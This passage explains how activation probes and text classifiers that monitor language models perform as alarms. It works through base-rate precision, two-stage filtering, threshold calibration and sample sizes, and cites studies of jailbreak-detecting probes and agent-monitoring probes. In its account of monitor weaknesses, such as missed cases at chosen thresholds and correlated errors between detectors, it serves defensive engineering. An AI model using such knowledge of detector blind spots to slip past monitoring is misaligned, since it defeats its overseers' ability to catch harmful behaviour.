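Using the highest-scoring token avoids diluting the signal, but any harmless token can then trigger a false positive. The selected probe uses the highest weighted average over any 10-token stretch, so a single odd token matters less. Training on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Rakuten's filter splits messages into pieces to keep its inputs short. This works better for detecting phone numbers than fraud, which a detector may recognise only from several parts of a conversation.

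A provider has to recheck a probe with every new version of the model it reads, although anchored probes can lose less accuracy than standard ones after small updates. Cunningham and colleagues developed their method on Claude Sonnet 4, but the system guarding Sonnet 4.5 needed a probe that reads Sonnet 4.5's activations. A sidecar's features come from A, so they don't change when B does. The bank would still have to check its thresholds, since the new B might write differently.

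### False alarms when bad inputs are rare

Suppose 1 input in 10,000 is bad, and a detector catches 90% of the bad inputs with a false-positive rate of 1%. If $\pi$ is the share of bad inputs, $r$ the share of them that the detector catches and $f$ the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f} = \frac{0.0001 \times 0.9}{0.0001 \times 0.9 + 0.9999 \times 0.01} \approx 0.9\%$$

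Out of a million inputs, the detector catches 90 of the 100 bad ones and also flags 9,999 harmless ones. A person reviewing the alarms would find about one real case in every 112 alarms.

A second stage can remove most of these false alarms. In the first two-stage example below, the second stage flags 90% of the bad inputs it receives and 1% of the harmless ones. In the next example, it makes many of the same mistakes as the first stage and flags 20% of the harmless inputs it receives. In the last example, a looser first stage catches 99% of bad inputs at a false-positive rate of 5.5%, and the second stage flags 91% of the bad inputs that the first stage caught.

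| Set-up | Inputs checked twice | Bad inputs caught | False alarms | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 0 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Second stage wrongly flags 1% | 10,089 | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Second stage wrongly flags 20% | 10,089 | 81 | 2,000 | 3.9% |
| Looser first stage, second wrongly flags 1% | about 55,000 | 90 | 550 | 14% |

The second stage helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. Cunningham and colleagues found less agreement between the scores of a probe and a text classifier than between the scores of two text classifiers. This supports combining a detector that reads activations with one that reads text. But they measured agreement on attempted jailbreaks, so the result doesn't show how often both detectors would flag the same harmless message.

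The looser first stage catches as many bad inputs as the original detector alone, but it sends over five times as many inputs to the second stage, which is affordable because that stage is cheap to run. Google DeepMind's interpretability team suggests adding AI agents that investigate why a model behaved suspiciously. These agents would be expensive to run, but they would handle only flagged cases and still cost less than human investigators.

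Many detectors have higher false-positive rates than the one in the example. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) tested probes that detect mistakes in how models use software tools. When the probes caught 90% of the mistakes, they also flagged about 34% of correct uses in 70-billion-parameter models and 50% to 60% in models with about eight billion parameters. If mistakes occurred in 1 in 10,000 uses, only about one alarm in 3,800 would be correct, even at the 34% rate.

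The same kind of detector can be useful when faults are common. If one in five names and dates in B's answers were invented, and a detector had the hallucination study's 70% recall and 10% false-positive rate, 64% of its alarms would be correct.

A probe with a good AUROC can still fail as an alarm at the chosen threshold. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested a probe on AI agents. The probe had an AUROC of 92.2% but caught none of 38 bad cases at a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms. Thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave 18.7% to 20.0% on new data. Gao had planned to test at least 40 bad cases and considers the evidence insufficient for a firm verdict on the probe.

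Gao also distinguishes the false-positive rate for one check from the rate for a whole task. If the bank checks each of 20 messages in a harmless conversation with a 1% false-positive rate, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or about 18%. The bank therefore has to decide whether its false-positive limit applies to messages or to conversations.

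The bank also needs enough harmless examples to check the false-positive limit. Another of Gao's tests had only 23. If a detector flags none of 23 independent examples, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 12%, at 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.05%, the bank would need about 6,000 harmless conversations with no false alarms. It can collect those from its ordinary traffic, but confirmed fraud cases will take much longer to gather.
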